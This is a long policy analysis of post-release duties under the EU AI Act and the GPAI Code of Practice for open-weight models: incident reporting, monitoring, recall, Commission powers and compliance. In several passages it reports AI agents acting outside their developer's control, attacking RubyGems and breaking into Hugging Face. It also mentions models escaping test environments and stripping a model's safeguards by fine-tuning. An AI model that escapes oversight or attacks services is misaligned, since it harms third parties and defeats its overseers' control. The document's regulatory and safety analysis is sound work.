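| 9. Related patterns found through monitoring | Partly | Forum posts, download counts and similar requests on its own service, but no logs from other copies |

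The provider can fill in five of the nine items, but only because the security company recovered the modified file. If the investigators had seen only the hospital's computers, as in the attack on the British schools, the provider could not have identified the model. It would probably never have become aware of its involvement, and so would not have filed a report.

Item 8 is the hardest because it requires the actual prompts and answers. The provider could test whether its saved copy of the model finds the same flaw when given a similar task. Success would show that the model was capable of the attack, but not what the attackers asked it to do.

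The Code does not penalise unavoidable gaps. Signatories provide the information "to the best of their knowledge" and record what they do not yet have. According to act legal, the duty is "not to know the unknowable immediately". But the final report must cover everything in Measure 9.2, and the Code does not specify what happens if some of that information never becomes available. It would be reasonable to apply the same standard there and let the provider state what it could not find out and how it tried.

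Gaps will be harder to excuse if the provider could have prepared for them. Recital (j) of the Code says that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory hears of an incident, so signatories have to start collecting information beforehand. For an open-weight model, this could include archiving every published version, embedding fingerprints, and saving popular modified copies before their creators delete them. After an incident, the signatory must keep its documentation for at least five years.

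### Does the clock reward not looking?

The deadlines depend on when a provider learns of an incident, so a provider that never looks for incidents may never have to report one. In the hospital example, a provider with no monitoring would not have seen the forum post, and might not have seen the security company's report unless someone contacted it directly. That provider would not have missed a deadline, while a more careful competitor would have had two days to write a report that could damage its own reputation.

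The Code makes searching for incidents a separate duty from reporting them. Under Measure 9.1, signatories must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell modifiers, users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities. A signatory that doesn't review these sources therefore breaches Measure 9.1 even if it meets every reporting deadline in Measure 9.3. Article 55 similarly requires providers that have not signed the Code to "keep track of" incidents as well as report them.

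This answer works only if the AI Office can tell a poor search from a good one. The Code does not specify how often, how thoroughly or in which languages a signatory must search. A signatory could read the English-language news once a month and claim to have complied. The Code also has no rule that treats a provider as aware of something it should have discovered.

The AI Office can learn of incidents without the provider, because a hospital or security company can write to it directly. It can then ask why the provider knew nothing. The Commission's enforcement powers include requesting information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A provider would have trouble explaining why it took a month to notice that a well-known security company had named its model in a public report.

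Fear of blame also discourages providers from looking for incidents. Recital (j) is meant to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A report on a modified copy could show that the provider underestimated how easily others could remove its safeguards. Providers will be more willing to search if the AI Office treats prompt, incomplete reports more leniently than long silences.

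### When does monitoring end?

In the Code's glossary, post-market monitoring lasts until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". This is a natural end point for a hosted model, but people can keep running an open-weight model long after its provider has retired it.

If the provider in the example had deleted the official files on 30 April, three days before the attack, its monitoring duty would, on a narrow reading, have ended that day, although the attackers already had their copy. A provider could also retire a model early to stop monitoring it.

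The wording allows a better reading, under which a model has not been retired from the market while cloud companies still offer it to customers in the EU, even if its developer has deleted its page. Under the Act, making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and the supplier need not be the original provider. Monitoring would then continue until commercial supply ended, possibly years later. This reading does not cover a model that survives only in private copies, and it leaves the provider dependent on decisions by companies it may not know.

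Incident reporting has no such cut-off. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", and Measure 9.1 requires the provider to search for incidents in addition to using the methods in Measure 3.5. The provider would therefore still have a strong obligation to report the hospital attack once it learned that its model was involved. The Code does not define when a model's lifecycle ends, so a provider could argue that it ends when the model is retired. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the Code's purpose, since an attack using an old copy can do as much harm as one using a current copy.

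Monitoring every model indefinitely would be an unreasonable burden, especially as newer models replace old ones. The Code's principle of proportionality suggests reducing monitoring gradually as a model's use declines. A provider could stop testing new modifications of a retired model but keep its reporting channel open, continue to search security reports for the model's name, and retain the original weights and fingerprints so that investigators can still identify a copy.

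## What can be done if published weights prove too dangerous?

A provider may learn from its own monitoring or a serious incident that it misjudged the risks of a model it has already published. For example, researchers might show that after a week of fine-tuning, the model can give useful guidance on making a biological weapon. The Code prescribes the same steps as for a hosted model, but several of them depend on control over the model that the provider has given up.

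### When a risk assessment fails after release

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues list examples. A condition that the signatory named in the report may have come true. The model may have gained abilities or tools, or people may be using it in a materially different way. A serious incident or near miss may have occurred, or better tests may suggest that the original assessment was wrong. Outsiders can bring about any of these once the model is public.

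The update must be based on a new full assessment, for which the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" without specifying how long. The signatory must give the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Affordances include access to tools and computing power, which other people can add even if the publisher never changes the file. A signatory can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. This exception suits a hosted service, whose users usually move to the new model, but old published weights stay in circulation.

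If a signatory no longer finds a model's risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict the model's supply, withdraw the model or recall it, "as necessary".

### What withdrawal and recall mean for a file

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Once deployers have received a system, recall is any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Measure 4.2 of the Code and Article 93 of the Act use the same terms for models without defining them, so the definitions for systems apply only by analogy.

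Returning model weights, as a customer would return a faulty toaster, achieves nothing because the sender can keep a copy. Only taking the weights out of service or disabling them would help. Both depend on the person who holds the copy, who can delete any expiry date or remote switch in the accompanying software.

Withdrawal is easier to apply to published weights. A model's supply chain includes the official download page, sites that host copies, and cloud companies that run the model for customers, and each can stop supplying it. Because only commercial supply counts as making a model available on the market, withdrawal would cover a cloud company, but probably not a volunteer who shares the file for free.

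The definitions of recall and withdrawal both depend on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds. A provider that asks every known host and licensee to delete a model has arguably recalled it, even if thousands of copies survive. If it only deletes its own download page, it has at most withdrawn the model. On this reading, it is legally possible to recall published weights, but doing so achieves much less than people would expect of a recall.

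Other companies in the chain have no clear duty to help. The Act defines importers and distributors only in relation to AI systems. If a high-risk system does not comply with the Act, its distributor must take corrective action or make sure that someone else does. The rules for models place no equivalent duty on sites that host weights.

### Attempts to take weights back

In February 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to download through several torrents, which let users' computers exchange pieces of a file directly. Someone also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

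GitHub then received Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March. Because Meta alleged that all or most of the linked copies infringed its rights in the same way, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice had no effect on the torrents, which have no central host that could delete the file.

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers published on 15 April 2024. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that the company deleted the model within hours, but that several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and the hosting site Hugging Face. Android Authority reported that the team apologised on 16 April for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, so Microsoft was correcting a procedural mistake rather than responding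 to a known danger.

OctoAI, a commercial host, also had a copy, and in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* it invited readers to try the model even though Microsoft had withdrawn it. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep updating the listing with the best available variant of the underlying model. Anyone searching for WizardLM-2 by name could have missed it.

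The third case involved actual misuse. Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into realistic speech, on 25 August 2025. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company removed the code on 5 September after finding that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. It also took down the weights of the largest version. A user had uploaded a copy the day before, and the Hugging Face collection *vibevoice-models* still offers it under the original MIT licence, which allows anyone to share it.

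In all three cases, copies outlasted the provider's attempt to remove them. WizardLM-2 spread in the few hours before its provider withdrew it. However, well-known failures are a biased sample, since a withdrawal that worked because nobody had copied the model would attract little attention.

The models were also much smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026, which fewer volunteers can store and fewer people can run at home. Many users of a very large model have to rely on a cloud company, which may agree to stop offering it. Withdrawal could therefore reduce the use of such a model more than it did for VibeVoice, but it would do little to stop an attacker who already has the file and suitable hardware.

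### What each remaining measure achieves

The effect of a measure depends on who already has a copy and whether they want to cooperate.

| Measure | People without a copy | Honest users with a copy | Attackers with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the official download | Have to find another source | Can continue as before | Can continue as before |
| Ask hosts to remove copies and derivatives | Find the model less easily | Lose hosted access, but keep local copies | Keep local copies |
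| Change the licence for later versions | Accept the new terms if they want the new version | Usually keep their rights to the old version | Ignore the licence |
| Publish a safer version | Get the safer version by default | Can choose to switch | Keep the old version |
| Warn users and authorities | Can choose another model | Can add safeguards or stop using the model | May learn what the old version can do |
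| Help defenders | Benefit if they are potential victims | Benefit if they are potential victims | Face better-protected targets |

Suppose a hypothetical model has 400,000 downloads in its first month and 100,000 in each later month. If the provider deletes the files after three months, people will already have downloaded them 600,000 times. If 70% of later visitors give up and the rest use a copy hosted elsewhere, the deletion prevents 70,000 downloads a month. Those who give up are probably the least determined, so the deletion does more to prevent casual misuse than planned attacks.

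### Hosting platforms

Hosting platforms can remove far more copies than the provider can, but the provider may have no legal right to make them do so. Meta could send a copyright notice because it had not allowed the public to share LLaMA, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. If a provider publishes a model under the MIT licence, anyone who follows the licence's terms may share copies, so the provider can only ask the host to remove them.

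The host then decides under its own rules. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed several models that imitated the Chinese president but left up similar models of Joe Biden. In one case, a Hugging Face co-founder cited the terms of some underlying software and the site's ban on impersonation without consent. Requests to remove dangerous models could have similarly uneven results unless providers and hosts agree on criteria beforehand.

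Derivatives are harder to remove than exact copies. GitHub could process Meta's notice against 403 repositories because it records which repositories are copies of others. Xu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's records linking fine-tuned models to their sources are often incomplete. The provider can supply file hashes to identify exact copies and compare weights to identify modified ones. The host must also decide whether every derivative is dangerous. A version fine-tuned to translate legal documents still contains most of the original model, so an attacker could probably recover the dangerous ability from it.

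Authorities might also use the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to accept notices of illegal content. If the AI Office had ordered a provider to withdraw a model, someone could argue that continuing to supply it commercially in the EU was illegal. The argument might not succeed, because an order under the AI Act would bind the provider rather than the host.

### Licences, new versions and warnings

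Measure 4.2 mentions "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions" as a way to restrict supply. A provider can change the terms for new downloads from its own page, but usually can't impose new terms on people who accepted the old ones. It would need to include a suitable clause in the licence before publication. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, used for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A licence could go further and end the right to share a model once the provider announces a recall. That would give the provider a legal claim against companies that continued to host the model.

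A safer version will attract more users if it is also better or cheaper. People downloading the model for the first time will usually choose the new version, and cloud companies can switch all their customers to it at once. The old version remains available to anyone who prefers it, and comparing the two may reveal what the provider removed. Measure 7.6 requires a full assessment before a deliberate change, which delays the safer version, so a provider that wants to respond quickly should prepare its tests in advance.

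Warnings work only if people know they are running the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. A business may buy software without knowing which model is inside it. The committee compares these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks. Replacing a model is easier than replacing telecoms hardware, but a company that has fine-tuned a model for a product would still need to adapt and test a replacement.

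The provider also has to decide how much to disclose. If it announces that an old version gives unusually good help with a particular kind of attack, it tells attackers which version to keep. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) lets signatories omit sensitive details from the summaries they publish, while the AI Office receives the full Model Report. The provider could therefore give the public a short warning and send the technical details to authorities and the organisations most at risk.

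Helping defenders is the only measure that reduces the danger from copies nobody can find. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the provider can run it on widely used programs and report the flaws to their maintainers. It can also give security companies examples of the attacks the model tends to produce. Repairing a flaw protects against every copy of the model, though organisations that are slow to install updates remain exposed. Biological risks are harder to reduce this way. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but better vaccines and early-warning systems take years to develop.

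### When is an incident resolved?

Under the Code's glossary, a serious incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible" and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Until then, the signatory must keep sending intermediate reports.

The Code requires a provider to rectify harm only "if possible". A provider can help a hospital restore its computers, for example, but it can't undo a death. It is unclear whether "if possible" also limits the duty to mitigate the remaining risk. If attackers still have copies of the model, a strict reader could say that the incident remains unresolved. The provider would then have to send about 13 reports a year for as long as the danger lasted.

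The definition supports a more practical reading, because it refers to measures the signatory has adopted, not to a result it has achieved. Once the provider has removed its files, contacted hosts, warned users and helped repair the flaw the attackers used, it can reasonably treat the incident as resolved. It would still have to assess the risk from the surviving copies under the rest of the Code, and might not be able to find the model's risks acceptable even though the incident is resolved.

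### What the Commission can demand

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) summarise the Commission's four main enforcement powers, which have different effects on an open-weight model.

| Article | Power | Use against a provider of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The provider can explain its tests and decisions, but has no logs from other people's copies |
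| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it | The AI Office can download the published version, but needs the provider's help with unpublished ones |
| 93 | Request mitigation, restricted supply, withdrawal or recall | The provider can stop its own supply and ask others to do the same |
| 101 | Impose fines | Effective mainly if the provider has money or business in the EU |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The fixed amount is higher for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that.

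*Article 93* lets the Commission request mitigation if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not mention an evaluation and requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could therefore act without testing the model first, although it would have trouble showing that a recall was necessary without evidence of the danger.

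The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This may suit open-weight providers better than a recall order, because a company can commit to things it controls. It could agree to keep its next model on its own servers until outside testers have examined it, or to pay to fix the software that the model it has already released can attack.

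Providers also have procedural rights. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to the EU's general market surveillance rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. Delay is riskier when anyone can download the model. At GLM-5.3's download rate, two weeks would add roughly 190,000 downloads. The Commission would therefore have good reason to treat a dangerous open-weight model as an urgent case.

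### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the recipients. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

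The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on other providers' models, and tips from whistleblowers. These could be especially useful for open weights, since outsiders are often the first to see a dangerous copy. But the office has limited capacity to follow up on the reports it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 just before the powers took effect.

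At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside the company's control. OpenAI and Anthropic could comply with such an order quickly because they keep their leading models on their own servers. Regnier's answer did not cover how the Commission would recall a model that anyone can download.

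The dispute over those incidents continued into the autumn. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report after its agents attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of both companies and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

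A publisher of open weights would find it harder to raise that objection, because its model is already on the market. But the Commission would have difficulty finding a useful measure to order once the weights are public.

### What an order could require

An order to recall published weights could require the provider to do everything in its power to stop their use. The provider might have to delete its files, shut down its own hosted service, write to known licensees and hosts, help identify modified copies, and report on the results. It could not carry out an order to disable every copy.

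Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for failing to comply with a requested measure, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that made a serious effort to comply would have a strong defence, even if many copies of the model survived. The Commission could instead fine the provider for inadequate assessment and mitigation before release. It might do so if the provider had tested only the version trained to refuse harmful requests, or had ignored evidence that others could easily remove the refusals. Such a fine would not remove existing copies, but it would give other companies a reason to test more carefully.

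Territorial reach also limits an order's effect. The Act regulates supply on the EU market, so a provider might comply by blocking downloads from EU addresses while leaving the file available elsewhere. Someone in the EU could get around the block, and an attacker outside the EU could still use the model against European targets. The block might even take the model away from honest European defenders while attackers kept it.

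Article 54 requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. This duty covers open-source models that have systemic risk. The AI Office can contact the representative, who must keep certain documents but has no more control over downloaded copies than the provider does.

If a foreign provider ignores an order, the Commission's influence depends on what the provider wants from Europe. A company that sells API access to EU customers or has European investors has a lot to lose, but one that only gives away weights and has no staff or assets in the EU may never pay a fine. The Commission could still ask cloud companies and hosting sites with EU operations to stop supplying the model, but its formal power to make requests under Article 93 covers only providers.

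### A shutdown duty limited to control

California's legislature took a different approach in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models passed in August 2024. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The final text defined this as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. An earlier version was less clear about copies held by other people, and supporters of open-weight models objected that nobody could promise to shut those down.

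The bill would have prohibited a developer from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer would have had to judge that risk before release, including what others could do by modifying the model. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut down resources that certain customers were using to train or run models, which could have stopped some copies that the original developer didn't control.

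Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly objecting that it regulated models by cost and size rather than by how people used them. The shutdown duty was therefore never tested in practice.

SB 1047 was much clearer than the EU's wording about what a developer would have to shut down. Under the Act and the Code, a publisher has to work out what "recall" means for copies it can't reach. But a duty like SB 1047's, which covers only the copies a developer controls, gives the developer no reason to contact hosts, warn users or help defenders after losing control. The EU's broader wording can include those measures. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to shut down the copies they control and take specified steps to reduce the danger from the rest.

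## Can an open-weight provider comply in full?

The Act keeps a provider responsible for its model after release, but publishing the weights takes away much of what the provider would need to act on that responsibility. This suggests that the Act and open weights may simply be incompatible. The argument has four steps:

1. The duties in Article 55 last for the model's whole life.
2. Publishing the weights ends the provider's control over the copies that other people hold.
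3. Only someone who has that control can perform some of the duties.
4. A duty that nobody can perform is incoherent, unless the law's real aim is to stop companies from getting into the position where it applies.

If all four steps hold, the rules either are incoherent for open-weight models or effectively ban them. Each step is partly true, so the conclusion depends on how far each one holds.

### Which duties continue after release?

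The duties in Article 55 have no end date, but much of the work that continues after release takes place inside the company and does not require access to anyone else's copy of the weights. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory to review its Framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, and to keep technical documentation for at least ten years. The signatory can also retest its own copy of the weights at any time. Under the Code, the duty to protect the weights from theft, which depends most on the provider having the only copy, ends when the weights are published.

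The Code also treats publishing weights as something signatories may do, which suggests that it is not a disguised ban. Measure 3.5 lists public weights as one way to give outside evaluators access, and its example of monitoring a model's hidden reasoning applies only to models whose weights are not public.

### How much control does a provider lose?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that hosting a model does not guarantee control either. In one experiment it cites, researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using only ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. But a host, unlike a publisher of weights, can inspect the training data, close the customer's account and delete the altered model.

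Gomes proposes moving some of the control from the model to the chips that run it. Chips could keep records of large training runs that inspectors could verify, and block heavy workloads that lack such a record. This would restore some oversight of published models, though not necessarily by the provider. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and large-scale verification are obstacles. Removing a model's refusals also takes so little computing power that a limit on heavy workloads would probably not prevent it. For now, a provider has to assume it will have no control over downloaded copies.

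### Effort and results

Many European legal systems distinguish between a duty to make a proper effort, such as a doctor's duty to treat a patient with care, and a duty to achieve a result, such as a courier's duty to deliver a parcel. A provider can still make an effort after it has lost control of its model.

Several of the duties after release extend only to what the provider knows. Signatories report on incidents "to the best of their knowledge", and they describe how other companies have built the model into their systems only as far as they are aware. Recital 115 of the AI Act covers serious incidents that occur "despite efforts" to prevent them, so an incident does not by itself show that the provider broke the law.

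Other provisions are stricter than they look. The Code uses the word "appropriate" throughout, and its glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider's hard work does not make a safeguard suitable if strangers can remove it in minutes. Measure 4.2 also imposes a duty to achieve a result, because it requires a signatory to ensure that unacceptable risks become acceptable, and will remain so, before it proceeds. A provider that publishes a model with unacceptable risks has not complied, however hard it tried, whereas a provider that searches carefully for incidents and misses one may still have complied.

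However, the provider can still achieve that result before it publishes the weights, either by keeping them on its own servers or by publishing a less dangerous model instead. The third step of the argument therefore leaves out timing, because the strictest duty applies while the provider still has full control.

### Can a provider plead an inability it chose?

The law sometimes excuses a party that cannot perform a duty, but EU courts generally accept a plea of force majeure only for abnormal and unforeseeable events outside the party's control, whose effects it could not have avoided with all due care. A provider that publishes its weights chooses to give up control and knows beforehand that it cannot reverse the decision, so it would probably struggle to use this defence for duties that publication made impossible to perform.

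The comparison is partly unfair because burning accounts is normally illegal and publishing weights is not. If a provider assessed the risks properly and then lost control of the model as expected, fining it for losing control would punish something the law allows. A provider should not be able to use its lack of control to excuse a poor assessment before release, but should be able to use it to explain why copies still exist afterwards.

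The usual methods of interpreting EU law support reading Measure 4.2 as requiring a provider to do whatever still reduces the risk after it publishes the weights. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on Commitment 8, interprets the Code by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. The report does not discuss open weights, but the same methods can be applied to Measure 4.2. It would be disproportionate to require a provider to disable every copy, since nobody could do it, but if the measure required nothing after publication, a provider could escape its duties by publishing sooner.

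*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis, finds contradictions within the rules and possible loopholes for open-source models and fine-tuning. It also finds omissions and misstatements in the code of practice, some of which could expose companies that rely on it. Christoph Winter, who edits a new legal commentary on these provisions, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". That makes compliance uncertain, but it also lets a court choose a reading that providers can follow.

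### The ten commitments

The table shows whether a signatory that publishes its weights can comply in full with each of the Code's commitments. Some commitments contain several tasks and need more than one answer.

| Commitment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Performable in full | The signatory writes and revises its own procedures, though carrying them out is subject to the limits below |
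| 2. Risk identification | Performable in full | It can write new risk scenarios at any time |
| 3. Risk analysis | Tests: performable in full. Monitoring: only by effort | It keeps a copy to test, but cannot see how other people use theirs |
| 4. Acceptance determination | Decision to publish: only before release. Withdrawal and recall: only by effort | A later decision cannot undo the release |
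| 5. Safety mitigations | Only before release. New safeguards: not performable on released copies | The people who hold the copies decide whether to change them |
| 6. Security mitigations | Only before release | The commitment ends once the weights are public |
| 7. Model Reports | Performable in full | It can update the report, though it may have less evidence to put in it |
| 8. Responsibility within the company | Performable in full | It concerns the signatory's own staff and management |
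| 9. Serious incident reporting | Only by effort | The signatory depends on other people to discover its model's involvement |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | Performable in full | It concerns the signatory's own records and publications |

Commitment 4 is difficult because Measure 4.2 covers the model's "use" as well as its release, and the glossary's definition of use includes use by other people. Taken literally, this might require a signatory that no longer finds the risks acceptable to stop strangers from running the model. But under the measure, signatories will only "proceed with" the use of a model if its risks are acceptable, and a company can proceed only with its own activities. The better reading is therefore that the signatory must stop using and supplying the model itself, and try to limit what others do.

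Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations throughout the model's lifecycle. After publishing the weights, a signatory cannot add a safeguard to a copy on someone else's computer. This matters only if the model needs another safeguard. If the risks are acceptable with every safeguard removed, the signatory satisfies Commitment 5 for as long as they remain so.

For Commitment 3, the industry paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* proposed that model providers need only receive, investigate and act on reports from the companies that use their models. Open-weight providers could perform that duty almost in full. The final Code calls for a broader search, but does not require the signatory to find every case of misuse.

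An open-weight provider can easily comply with Commitment 8, which covers who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory is presumed to comply if it divides the work among four groups in a way that suits the risks. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create. A separate executive, with no responsibility for those businesses, supports and monitors their work. An audit function checks whether the arrangements are adequate. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. The commitment matters more when a company plans to publish weights, because the independent executive has to object before the upload. If the company hosts the model instead, these people can still correct a bad decision after launch.

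A provider can therefore comply in full if its model is safe enough to release without any safeguard that depends on the provider keeping control of the model. The provider of a more dangerous model can comply only by not publishing the weights.

### One decision for the whole life of the model

Supporters of open weights can accept this reading and still object to its effect. If most of the duties depend on one decision before release, that decision has to allow for everything that might happen later, whereas a company that hosts its model can revisit its decision every few months.

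A simple formula shows how much difference this could make. Let s be the score that an attacker can reach today, e an allowance for errors in the tests, g the amount by which better methods raise the score every six months, and n the number of six-month periods that the decision must cover. If L is the highest acceptable score, the provider may proceed only if

s + e + n × g ≤ L.

Suppose L is 40, e is 5 and g is 3 (all figures are invented). A host that reassesses its model every six months has n = 1, so it can accept a score of up to 32. A publisher that expects people to use the weights for four years has n = 8, so it can accept a score of only 11. If the gains shrink by 30% each six-month period, they add up to about 9.4 points over the four years, and the publisher's limit rises to about 26. The publisher's limit therefore depends heavily on a forecast of future gains that the host hardly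 needs to make.

The stricter limit comes on top of the difference in safeguards. The host's s is the score an attacker can reach despite filters and account checks, while the publisher's is the score with the refusals removed.

As models improve, more of them will exceed any fixed limit. *Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), raises the possibility that some models will eventually be too capable for any safe form of open release. It describes not releasing such models openly as a natural consequence of robust risk policy that might be the safest course for society. Models could reach the limit for cyber offence soon, because no tested safeguard reliably keeps hacking skills out of a model that is good at programming.

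Calling this a disguised ban is only partly fair. The Code states openly that a signatory may not release a model with unacceptable risks, and the same rule applies to a hosted model whose safeguards fail. The limit can also move, since better filtering of training data or faster repair of software flaws would let more capable models pass. But if neither improves quickly enough, the effect on leading models will be the same as a ban. Providers will then have to consider intermediate options, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. *Beyond the Binary* compares this to the controlled access that UK Biobank gives to medical data. The provider would have to keep protecting such a model, because its weights would not be publicly available for download.

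An equally serious problem is that signatories set their own tiers, so a company that wants to publish a model could choose a limit the model easily meets. The Code could therefore stop a cautious company from releasing a model while a bolder signatory releases an equally dangerous one. Only scrutiny by the AI Office would prevent this.

### Who thinks the rules are workable?

CFG accepts open release in principle. *Beyond the Binary* describes the Code as encouraging open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring is difficult after release. Most of the useful work is indeed in these measures, but nothing in the Code lets a signatory replace monitoring with extra work before release, so it has to do both. CFG also worries that the Act could create a two-tier system, in which closed models face rigorous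 scrutiny and equally capable open ones get very little.

In March 2025, Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, objected to making every developer assess the same four risks. Its comment on the third draft of the Code, *EU AI Act* (2025), accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers can measure and mitigate. It argued that the other three gave open developers "an impossible challenge" because there was no scientific consensus on how to show that a developer had taken proper care. Large companies could produce results that looked relevant, it said, but small teams that rely on shared, open research could not.

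The final Code kept all four risks, but later events have weakened part of the objection. Hugging Face described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents acting outside the company's control broke into Hugging Face itself in 2026, and that the EU's technology commissioner has cited the attack as a warning. The break-in does not show, however, that a small team can measure this risk well enough to set the tiers that Measure 4.1 requires. The Code allows qualitative estimates and lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for support, but it does not let a signatory treat a risk as acceptable because it is hard to measure.

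*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, rejects the whole approach, arguing that limiting the inherent risk of AI models makes as little sense as limiting that of electric motors, which would only make the motors useless. The article expresses hope for relief for open-source projects in particular. The comparison is least convincing for published weights, because a manufacturer can recall a faulty motor, and its customers cannot copy the motor for free.

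Gomes expects that if open weights are restricted without a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules, where regulators can see less. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised processors that large models need. In many other countries, downloading weights is one of the few ways to run an advanced model without sending data abroad. Gomes's concern is a good reason to pair restrictions with other forms of access, but a weaker argument for publishing a particular dangerous model, since older and less capable weights would remain available.

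Other critics want the rules applied more strictly. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter calls for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, up to fines and removing models from the market. It also argues that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own reports, so the EU needs the capacity to check evaluation results and computing use. This matters especially for open weights, because although anyone can check the provider's results once a model is public, it is then too late to stop the release.

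### What signatories claim about released weights

By signing the Code, companies such as Mistral AI, OpenAI and Google imply that publishing weights is compatible with it. This is weak evidence for the most capable models, because a signatory can keep those models on its own servers, as OpenAI and Google have done. The public may also never see how a signatory justified a release, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

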